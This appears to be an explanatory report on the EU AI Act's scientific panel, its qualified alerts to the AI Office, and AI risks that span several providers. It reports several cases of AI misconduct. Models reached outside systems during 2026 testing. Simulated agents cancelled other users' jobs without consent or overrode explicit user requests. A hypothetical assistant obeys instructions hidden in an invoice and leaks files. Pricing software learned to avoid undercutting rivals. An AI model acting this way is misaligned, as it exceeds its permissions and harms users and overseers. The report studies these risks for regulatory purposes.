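# Qualified alerts by the EU AI Act's scientific panel and risks that span several AI providers

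## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and its expert panel

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains a chapter of rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission supervises these models individually, but a danger can span the models of several companies, and it is then less clear who can warn of it. The obvious candidate is a panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can send the Commission's AI Office a formal, reasoned warning called a "qualified alert".

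### Models and providers

The Act treats models and systems separately. A system is something people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and national authorities supervise most systems. A model is the trained component inside a system. Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. This definition applies however the company releases the model. The only exception is for models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

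A provider is the company or body that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or for free. It can be based anywhere in the world. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is placed on the market when it is first made available in the Union by any route, including a programming interface, a download, a cloud service, or an app with the model inside.

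The Commission also treats a model that the public never uses as being on the market if a company runs it for internal processes that are essential to a service it sells or that affect people's rights in the Union. Other purely internal uses are exempt, but in an earlier set of answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission withholds that exemption from models with systemic risk. The line between development and use matters in practice because the incidents of 2026, in which several companies' models reached outside systems, happened during testing.

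### What counts as systemic risk

The Act's heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines by several conditions that must all hold. This differs from the term's original meaning in finance, where it usually refers to the collapse of one bank causing others to fail.

The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This standard changes as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2024 may be ordinary by the end of 2026. Applying it requires knowing what other companies' models can do. A harm that a less capable model could cause just as easily falls outside the definition, even if the harm is serious.

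The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the models' reach (roughly, how many people and firms depend on them) or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects may be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so the Commission does not have to wait for harm to occur.

Lastly, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it, and then to the users of those products. A fault that stays inside one app does not meet this condition.

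In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists examples such as models interfering with critical infrastructure, models copying themselves or training other models, and disinformation that threatens democratic values. Its last example is the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction whose effects reach "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". This example comes closest to a risk that spans several companies' models, but a recital only helps to interpret the Act's articles and creates no duties of its own.

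### Two routes to classification

A model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways under Article 51.

Under the first, a model belongs in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission or the provider can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. Because benchmark results can be disputed, the Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion additions and multiplications). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will reach it.

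To challenge the presumption, a provider must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Training computation is a stand-in for capability, and an imperfect one. A company may get a very capable model out of less computation by using better data or better methods, and such a model would stay under the line. The second route exists for cases like that. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the panel, that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first group. It must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

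- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of computation
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its results on benchmarks and evaluations
- its reach in the market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
- the number of registered end-users

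All of these describe a single model. Annex XIII has no entry for how a model behaves alongside other companies' models, or for a weakness it shares with them. The Commission can classify models from several companies, but it must decide on each one separately, based on that model's own features.

### What providers then have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. There are exceptions for some open-source models. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more duties:

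- to evaluate the model by standard methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level
- to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay
- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure against attack

The ceiling for fines under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

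Each provider has these duties for its own models. It must report a serious incident with its model to the AI Office, but Article 55 does not require it to find out whether a competitor's model had the same kind of incident, so any comparison has to be made by someone who receives both reports.

Much of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its safety and security chapter explains how a provider of a model with systemic risk can carry out the Article 55 duties. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. However, recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. It adds that they create no presumption of conformity, so a company that has signed the Code can still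 be in breach of the Act.

### Who supervises, and since when

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive competence to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so national authorities have no enforcement role over these models as such. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does the work, and under Article 3(47) every reference to the AI Office is legally a reference to the Commission. The panel's warnings to the AI Office therefore go to the body that can also investigate and fine.

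The AI Office works alongside three advisory bodies. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, usually called the AI Board, brings together representatives of the member states. Jean Carberry was its chair in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Advisory Forum brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. The third body is the scientific panel, and only the panel can issue qualified alerts.

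Providers' duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though companies with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and order measures began only on 2 August 2026. Days before that date, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36, which is small for a unit that evaluates the world's most capable models.

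Article 90, on qualified alerts, is in the same part of the Act as those powers and took effect on the same day. Before August 2026, the panel had no legal basis for sending an alert.

The Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, did not change the 2024 rules on the panel and its alerts. None of its 43 numbered amendments to the Act concerns Article 68, which sets up the panel, or Articles 88 to 94, which cover alerts, requests for information, evaluations and the measures that may follow. Articles 51 to 55 and the definitions of a general-purpose model and of systemic risk are also unchanged. The postponements to December 2027 and August 2028 concern high-risk AI systems and do not change the dates for general-purpose models.

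The Omnibus changes a few provisions related to the panel. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles the AI Office to adequate resources, subject to the budget procedure. Article 69 now ties the fees that member states may have to pay for the experts' advice to the Commission's rates. The Omnibus also extends the AI Office's exclusive supervision to most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model. The Office therefore supervises many of the large companies' products as well as their models.

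### The scientific panel

Under Article 68, the panel's purpose is to support enforcement of the AI Act. (It is unrelated to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which has a similar name.) Its first task under Article 68(3) is to alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks at Union level. The panel also helps develop templates, as well as tools and methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks. It advises on classifying models, including whether a model has systemic risk. It can assist national market surveillance authorities at their request and help with cross-border cases. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that individual members may also evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf under Article 92.

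Several of these tasks make little sense if the panel looks at only one company's model. A benchmark is only useful if it is run on many models, and judging whether a model has high-impact capabilities requires comparing it with the most advanced models on the market. The panel should therefore see patterns across providers in its ordinary work, though this doesn't settle whether the law allows it to send a warning about them.

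The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules for the panel. The Commission sets the number of members for each term after consulting the AI Board, up to a maximum of 60. Terms last two years and are renewable. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not be employed by a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the secretariat.

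The Commission must also appoint at least one and at most three nationals from each EU member state and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the other countries in the European Economic Area. The minimum does not apply if a country has no suitable applicant or if meeting it would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Nationals of these countries must together make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

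The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page gives the names and nationalities of all 60 panel members. Forty-nine come from the EU or the wider European Economic Area, one more than the minimum of 48. Every EU member state has at least one member, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three. Liechtenstein has none. The remaining 11 members include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, one of the founders of deep learning, and the American policy researcher Miles Brundage. Most members work in universities. Their fields include capability evaluation, offensive cyber risk and the measurement of computation. The Commission also lists "emergent systemic risks", which would most naturally cover a danger spread over several models.

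The Commission adopted the implementing regulation for the scientific panel on 7 March 2025 and opened the call for candidates on 16 June (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and had until 14 September to apply. More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), whose professor Judith Simon was appointed to the panel. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, nearly 15 months after adopting the regulation (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

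By then Article 68 had applied for ten months. The delay did not prevent any alerts, since Article 90 did not yet apply, but it left the AI Office without a panel to advise it on classification or test methods for most of providers' first year under the new duties.

The panel's members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. By early November 2026 the members had recommended Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on the risks of advanced AI, as chair and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian specialist in AI policy, as vice-chair. Uuk refers to both by those titles later that month. The panel first met in person on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the members spent that afternoon scoping their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation,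 weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

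## What a qualified alert is and what follows from one

Article 90 of the Act sets out when the scientific panel may send a qualified alert, what the alert must contain, and what the Commission may do with it. The rest of the procedure is in the implementing regulation on the panel.

### The two grounds

The panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (the risk ground). It may also send one if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 and so belongs in the systemic-risk class (the classification ground).

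An alert on the risk ground is about a danger, and the model may already have been classified as posing systemic risk for years. The classification ground concerns a model's legal status, so the panel doesn't have to identify a particular harm. It suits a model whose provider never notified the Commission, or one that performs like the most advanced models although its training stayed under the computation threshold.

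The Act does not define "concrete" or "identifiable". On an ordinary reading, the panel must be able to describe the harm and how the model would contribute to it. A general worry that models are becoming too capable would not be enough. "At Union level" presumably excludes harm confined to one town or one firm's customers, but the Act sets no minimum number of affected people or countries.

It is also unclear whether the risk has to be systemic in the strict sense of Article 3(65). Article 90 is headed "Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel", and Article 68(3) describes the panel's task in the same terms. Yet the risk ground omits the word "systemic" and covers any general-purpose model. The panel would be wise to show that the risk also meets the stricter definition, because some of the powers the AI Office might want to use afterwards depend on it.

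"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel needs reasons it can write down, but not proof. The Act requires more when the consequences for the provider are heavier. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". A lower standard makes sense for the panel because it cannot investigate a company itself.

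An alert must contain at least:

- the provider's point of contact
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative

The first item contains a small slip in referring to the provider of the model "with systemic risk", since the classification ground exists for models not yet classified that way. The sensible reading is that the panel names the contact point of whichever provider the alert concerns.

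### One alert, step by step

Suppose an independent laboratory publishes tests in February 2027 of a model already classified as having systemic risk. In the tests, the model finds and exploits flaws in electricity grid control software without expert help. Grid operators in nine member states use that software. Three panel members read the results and conclude that the provider's safeguards would not stop an attacker.

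Under Article 7(2) of the European Commission's implementing regulation, panel members may decide at any time to prepare an alert on their own initiative. They will not be paid for this work, because the regulation provides fees only for tasks the AI Office has requested. As few as three members can also request a hearing with outside experts or companies, which the Chair may then have the secretariat organise. The secretariat must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions, which could reveal to the provider that the panel is looking into its model.

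The members then put their draft to the whole panel, where a majority of all members must vote to adopt it. Under Article 18, the panel sends the alert and its supporting evidence through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. The interface must also let the panel correct, modify or withdraw an alert, for example if the laboratory later finds a mistake in its tests.

The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, counted from the day it receives the complete version. If the alert arrives on Monday 1 March, the AI Office has until 15 March. Suppose it asks for the laboratory's test logs on 10 March. Under Article 19(2), the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies them. If the logs arrive on 24 March, the AI Office appears to get a new two-week period, until 7 April, rather than just the five days it had left.

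The regulation does not limit the number of such requests, so the AI Office could delay its decision for a long time by repeatedly asking questions. The panel's best protection is to send a thorough alert. The regulation also allows the AI Office to put its questions to the "requesting member", a term that fits the separate procedure in which a rapporteur asks a provider for information. An alert has no requesting member, because the whole panel adopts it. In practice, the members who drafted it would probably answer.

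By the end of the two weeks, the AI Office must decide whether to launch any measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, but it doesn't have to finish an investigation by then. If it wants to act, it first informs the AI Board. The secretariat, in consultation with the Chair, then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures. If the AI Office decides against any measures, it must close the alert.

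The AI Office has few duties when it closes an alert. Article 16 requires it to notify the panel and give reasons when it refuses a rapporteur's request for information from a provider, but Article 19 requires neither when it closes an alert. Article 19 also doesn't require it to tell the Board about the closure, and sets no consequence for missing its deadline. In the example, the three members might learn only that the alert's status in the interface had changed. The panel could partly fill this gap by agreeing with its secretariat, in the rules of procedure, on how to follow up an alert, but those rules cannot impose new duties on the AI Office as a regulator.

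The provider has no formal part in these steps either. The regulation gives it no right to see a draft alert or to comment before the panel votes. Its procedural rights under Article 94 apply later, when the Commission uses its powers against the provider.

### The powers that an alert can set off

The least intrusive power is the request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission may require a provider to hand over the documentation that it has to keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information necessary to check whether it complies with the Act. In the example, the AI Office might ask for the provider's own tests of the model's hacking ability and for its assessment of the risk to infrastructure. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may talk to the provider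 first, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. (The panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf, but that is a separate procedure and requires no alert.)

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model either to check a provider's compliance when the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert on the risk ground. The AI Office must consult the Board before any evaluation, which is a stronger requirement than informing it.

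*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the rules for evaluations, allows the Commission to request the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may get every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, which could otherwise show the company which weaknesses they are looking for. The Commission normally recruits outside evaluators through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A member who helped write the alert in the example could therefore test the model, if the Commission finds the member independent enough.

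The evaluation route for systemic risks applies only to models "with systemic risk". If the panel sends an alert on the risk ground about a model outside that class, the AI Office must either use the compliance route or have the Commission first designate the model as one with systemic risk.

Article 93 contains the measures that change what a provider may do. The Commission may request that a provider:

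- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to the "serious and substantiated concern" mentioned above
- restrict the availability of the model, withdraw it or recall it

Despite the word "request", a provider that fails to comply can be fined under Article 101. The provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. In the example, the provider might promise to block user requests involving grid control software and to give full access only to vetted security firms.

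This process could take months, and the Act sets no timetable for it after the first two weeks. In urgent cases, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. But the Commission must first find that the provider has, on the face of it, infringed the Act. A suspicion that the model is dangerous is not enough, so an alert meant to support an emergency order should also explain which duty the provider seems to have broken.

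### What the alert itself changes

artificialintelligenceact.eu describes an alert as something that allows the Commission to exercise these powers, which could give the impression that the powers depend on it. They do not. The AI Office can monitor providers, request information and evaluate models without an alert, and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. In autumn 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents. The panel contributed questions, but the European Commission's notice about them makes no mention of an alert.

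An alert does not oblige the Commission to use its powers. Under Article 90(2), the Commission "may" exercise them, and Article 19 of the implementing regulation confirms that this is optional by allowing the AI Office to close an alert without any measure. According to Recital 163, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", which sounds automatic, but an article prevails over a recital.

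An alert therefore legally requires the AI Office to make a decision. The Office must evaluate a written case and choose, in principle within two weeks, between launching a measure and closing the file, whereas without an alert it can put off a concern indefinitely. This effect is modest, but it may matter for an office with few evaluators and many models to watch. An alert also leaves a record, so if the AI Office closes one and the harm then occurs, it will have to explain why it did so.

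### Designation and two drafting problems

For an alert on the classification ground, the natural result is that the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk, and the provider takes on the duties in Article 55. Under Article 52, the Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and only for reasons that have arisen since.

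Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert "pursuant to Article 90(1), point (a)", which is the risk ground. One would expect it to cite point (b), the classification ground, because designation settles how a model is classified. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still cites point (a), so the Digital Omnibus did not correct the reference.

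The cross-reference is probably a mistake. Recital 113 describes alerts as a way for the panel to make the AI Office aware of models that should possibly be classified as having systemic risk. Article 51 also provides for designation after an alert, and does not limit it to either ground. Another cross-reference, in Article 91(3), is certainly wrong. It cites Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks, but that paragraph covers the selection of experts, and the tasks are in Article 68(3). The implementing regulation cites the right paragraph.

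The literal text of Article 52(4) has some justification, because a model outside the systemic-risk class can pose a concrete risk, and designating the model then makes it possible to evaluate that risk. This would explain why the article mentions the risk ground, but not why it leaves out the classification ground.

The answer makes little practical difference. If a provider objected that the panel had used the wrong ground, the Commission could reply that it had designated the model on its own initiative, which it does under the same Annex XIII criteria. The panel can also avoid the dispute by relying on both grounds when the facts support them, which Article 90 does not prevent.

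The other problem is that Article 19 of the implementing regulation requires the AI Office to close an alert if it launches no measure under Articles 91 to 93. Designation falls under Article 52, so it is not one of those measures. Suppose the panel sends an alert about a model that used too little computation to trigger the presumption but whose published benchmark results match the best on the market. The AI Office agrees and needs no further information. Read literally, Article 19 requires it to close the alert even though the Commission is preparing to designate the model, as the panel wanted.

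The gap may come from Article 90(2), which refers only to powers "in this Section", while designation belongs to an earlier chapter. The gap does not block designation. The Commission's power to designate comes from the Act, which an implementing regulation cannot narrow, and Article 52 does not require the alert to be open when the Commission decides. The AI Office could also first send the provider a short request for information, which would keep the alert open because it is a measure under Article 91.

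If the AI Office closes the alert, it has no duty under Article 19 to bring in a rapporteur and two contributors, so the panel may lose its formal role in a decision that it prompted. A count of closed alerts would also be a poor guide to how often the AI Office rejected the panel's warnings, because some closed alerts might have led to a designation.

### Other ways to warn the AI Office

The AI Office can also learn of a problem from a provider's serious incident report, a complaint by a company that builds on a model, or an opinion of the panel. These differ from an alert in who can start them and what the AI Office then has to do.

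| Route | Who starts it | What it is about | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Panel members, with the support of a majority of the panel | A suspected risk from a model, or a model that may belong in the systemic-risk class | The AI Office has two weeks to launch a measure or close the alert |
| Serious incident report | The provider of a model with systemic risk, which must report | A serious incident with its own model and possible corrective measures | The AI Office receives the information; the Act sets no deadline for a response |
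| Downstream complaint | A company whose AI system contains the model | An alleged breach of Articles 53 to 55 | The Commission examines it, without a fixed deadline |
| Panel opinion | The AI Office, or panel members themselves | Any of the panel's tasks, such as classification or test methods | The AI Office receives advice, which the secretariat normally publishes |

The Act defines a serious incident as one that has already led to certain kinds of harm, such as a person's death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In the example of the electricity grids, nothing has happened outside a laboratory, so the provider may have no serious incident to report. The panel can warn before anyone suffers harm, but the provider knows far more about its own model and must report serious incidents.

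A complaint under Article 89, like an alert, must give the provider's contact point, the facts and the reasons. But a complaint must allege that the provider has infringed the Act, while an alert can concern a model whose provider has complied with it. Complainants must identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), although people with a professional connection to a provider can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool.

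If a complaint leads to proceedings for a fine, the 2026 regulation requires the Commission to hear the complainant before dropping the proceedings. The panel has no equivalent right when the AI Office closes an alert.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to any person or organisation, but it does not accept complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. An independent researcher who neither builds on a model nor works with its provider therefore has no formal way to complain under those articles after finding a dangerous weakness in the model. The researcher can still write to members of the panel, who may use the information in an alert.

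The panel can also give an opinion instead of an alert. The implementing regulation sets no voting threshold for opinions and leaves the details to the panel's rules of procedure. An opinion can deal with a whole field, such as how to test models for hacking ability, and need not identify a particular model as a risk. Opinions are also more visible than alerts, because Article 12 requires the secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations unless this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or strategic interests of the Union.

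That list does not mention alerts by name. An alert is arguably a kind of opinion, since alerting is among the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), but the requirement for a secure interface suggests that the Commission expected to handle alerts confidentially. If so, the panel faces a trade-off between an alert, which obliges the AI Office to decide but may not be made public, and an opinion, which is made public but sets no deadline for the AI Office.

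## What makes a risk depend on several providers

An alert is simple to write when the danger comes from one company's model, but harder when the danger appears in several companies' models or arises only when those models are used side by side. These cross-provider risks fall into four kinds, depending on how the models contribute to the harm.

### Four kinds of risk and two questions

A shared fault is the same defect appearing separately in several companies' models. For example, assistants from three companies might each, without help from the others, obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in an emailed invoice and send the attacker confidential files. At first sight, the testing incidents of 2026 look like an example of a shared fault.

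Models from different companies can cause harm through their interaction. Suppose a hospital's ordering agent runs on one company's model and orders extra medicine whenever deliveries slow down. The wholesaler's agent runs on another company's model and rations deliveries whenever orders jump. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they can turn a brief delay into a shortage.

Accumulation occurs when small contributions from several providers add up to a large total. Suppose eight companies' assistants make it easy to appeal against official decisions, and each adds 5% to the courts' caseload. The courts could absorb a 5% increase, but a 40% increase might leave people waiting years for a ruling.

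Common dependence means that many users rely on similar models or on the same infrastructure, so their failures coincide. Banks may buy their advice assistants from different companies, but if the underlying models all react alike to a false report, millions of customers may sell the same shares on the same morning. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) examines this kind of synchronised selling by client-facing agents that share a few models. Models that run in the same data centre can also fail together.

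To tell these apart, it helps to ask whether one model alone would pose the risk and whether one provider alone could remove it. One can answer the first question by imagining that all the other companies' models are gone and checking whether a serious risk remains.

| Kind | Would one model alone pose the risk? | Could one provider remove it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fault | Yes | Yes, in its own model |
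| Interaction | No | Sometimes, if its model can break the loop |
| Accumulation | No, its share is too small | No, it can only take away its own share |
| Common dependence | No, the harm comes from many failures at once | No, it can only make its own model fail differently |

When several models share a fault, each model poses a separate risk. If three assistants leak files, each provider can end the risk to its own customers, and a warning about one assistant makes sense without mentioning the others. Comparing the assistants is still useful, because the same fault in three models suggests a common cause, such as overlapping training data, and gives the AI Office a reason to check a fourth.

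The other three kinds don't break down like this, which makes them ecosystem risks. In the courts example, each model's share is harmless without the rest, and a provider that withdrew its assistant would only bring the increase down from 40% to 35%. In the hospital example, the wholesaler's provider could perhaps break the loop by making its agent ignore sudden jumps in orders. But it would first have to know how the hospital's agent behaves, and that agent could get into a similar loop with its next supplier. The first question therefore decides whether something is an ecosystem risk, and the second shows who would have to act. (Whether an alert may cover such a risk is a separate legal matter.)

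Whether a risk depends on several providers can change with market shares. If one of the eight companies accounted for 33 of the 40 percentage points, its model alone would pose most of the danger. If every bank used the same company's model, the failures would coincide, but the risk would depend on only one provider. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) puts this case in a separate category, "single-model systemic risks".

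The best-known classification in this area comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). It is based on the goals of AI agents, meaning systems that act with some autonomy, rather than on which company made them. It distinguishes three ways groups of agents fail: miscoordination, when agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, when agents cooperate although they should compete. The paper also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, such as unequal information and feedback loops.

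All three failures can occur between copies of one company's model, so a multi-agent risk is not necessarily a cross-provider risk. But the classification supports separating shared faults from the other risks. Hammond and colleagues exclude shared faults because they leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. They do include correlated failures among similar models, and they warn that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally.

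Insurers have a practical reason to make similar distinctions, since one event could lead many clients to file claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes single points of failure, correlated losses from a shared trigger, and systemic risk from interactions between agents, such as one used by JPMorgan Chase and one used by Goldman Sachs. Common dependence covers the first two, but they need different remedies. A second data centre helps against an outage but not against models that make the same mistake.

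### Experiments with interacting agents

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving people whose requests compete. In one, a single agent, the coordinator, acted for everyone. In the other, each person had their own agent, and the agents could communicate. The 77 simulated scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging code before a release.

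The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. In the computing budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. In the clinic setting, an agent had to book an urgent patient in time and find a new date for the patient who lost their slot. When the facts about the urgent patient arrived over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents did both in 57% of cases, and the coordinator did so in 93%.

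The study tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, but each team of agents used only one model. It shows that separate agents can produce poor results together, but not whether mixing different companies' models makes those results worse.

One of its findings looks more like a shared fault. In the group orders and bookings, at least one agent made a change that went against a user's explicit request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. This happened with all four models in the test, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. It happens in teams that use only one company's agents, so each provider can look for the problem in its own model and try to fix it.

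Another behaviour varied between companies. In the computing-budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. The behaviour is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it may lower scores, because runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

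A small driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues comes closer to showing harm without a faulty model. They trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian rule that they move left. In simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each model had learned a valid rule, and although both came from one company, two companies' models could differ in the same way. One might still blame the deployment, since a car trained for Indian roads should not be used on American roads.

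The closest evidence of real harm comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. A 2020 study by Assad and colleagues, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. The programs probably learned to avoid undercutting each other. Drivers actually paid these prices, but the software was much simpler than a general-purpose model.

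*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such failures are frequent across repeated trials and cannot be reduced to individual agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, concludes that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents. For the panel, though, the difference between an agent and a model matters. Nine agents that are copies of one model have only one provider, who can test them together before release. A failure that needs several agents is a cross-provider risk only if it also needs models from several companies.

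### When different companies' models fail alike

There is better evidence that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. The comparison includes only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so two good models don't count as similar just because both were right.

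When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in the first set, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. A shared developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

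The researchers then simulated a job market with real résumés and job descriptions. Twenty firms each picked a model at random, used it to rank the applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so only part of the gap is unfair exclusion.

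Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents doesn't solve this. They take the part of each agent's trades that a gap between the market price and an asset's true value does not explain. If this part has variance σ² for each of N agents, and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of the group's average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

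The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, because their independent quirks cancel out, but the second term stays the same. In a test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, the second term was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021, so even an unlimited number of such agents would remove only about half of the variation.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated trades, while sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. With only 21 pairs, the test could easily have missed a small provider effect like the one Kim and colleagues found. Still, both studies suggest that buying from more companies gives less protection than one might expect.

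Ross and colleagues also simulated a whole market. When information was accurate, adding AI traders brought prices closer to the asset's true value. When eight comments in every round falsely called the asset overvalued, the pricing error at full AI participation rose to five to seven times the baseline. Each simulated market contained only one AI model, along with traders that bought and sold at random, so the experiment measures the effect of a single model's copies. The danger across companies is an inference from the separate correlation test.

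In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) put 15 trading agents in one simulated market, five each on small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, and changed only the wording of a news item. The agents on Mistral's model, a third of the total, placed 17.5% of the orders after a factual version of a layoff announcement and 57.4% after a version that explained the layoffs. Across 30 paired runs, the combined orders of all 15 agents went from 54 net sales to 55 net purchases.

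When the announcement was about issuing new shares, its wording again changed which models traded, but the shifts cancelled out and net sales fell only from 29 to 26. Three companies' models may therefore offset one another on one day and behave almost like a single model on another. A regulator that counts the providers in a market would miss this difference. The study did not measure whether prices became less accurate, so it shows changes in behaviour but does not establish harm.

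Failures can also coincide because agents receive the same input. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose a service, and at most eight of their requests could succeed. In some groups, all nine agents got the same random number, while in others each agent got a different one. The full set of prompts was the same in both conditions, and agents chose each service at nearly the same rate. But in two of the models, Sol and Gemini, the groups with different numbers completed more requests. An evaluator reading the answers one by one would have found nothing wrong. This study was also a simulation, and it reports results for each model separately.

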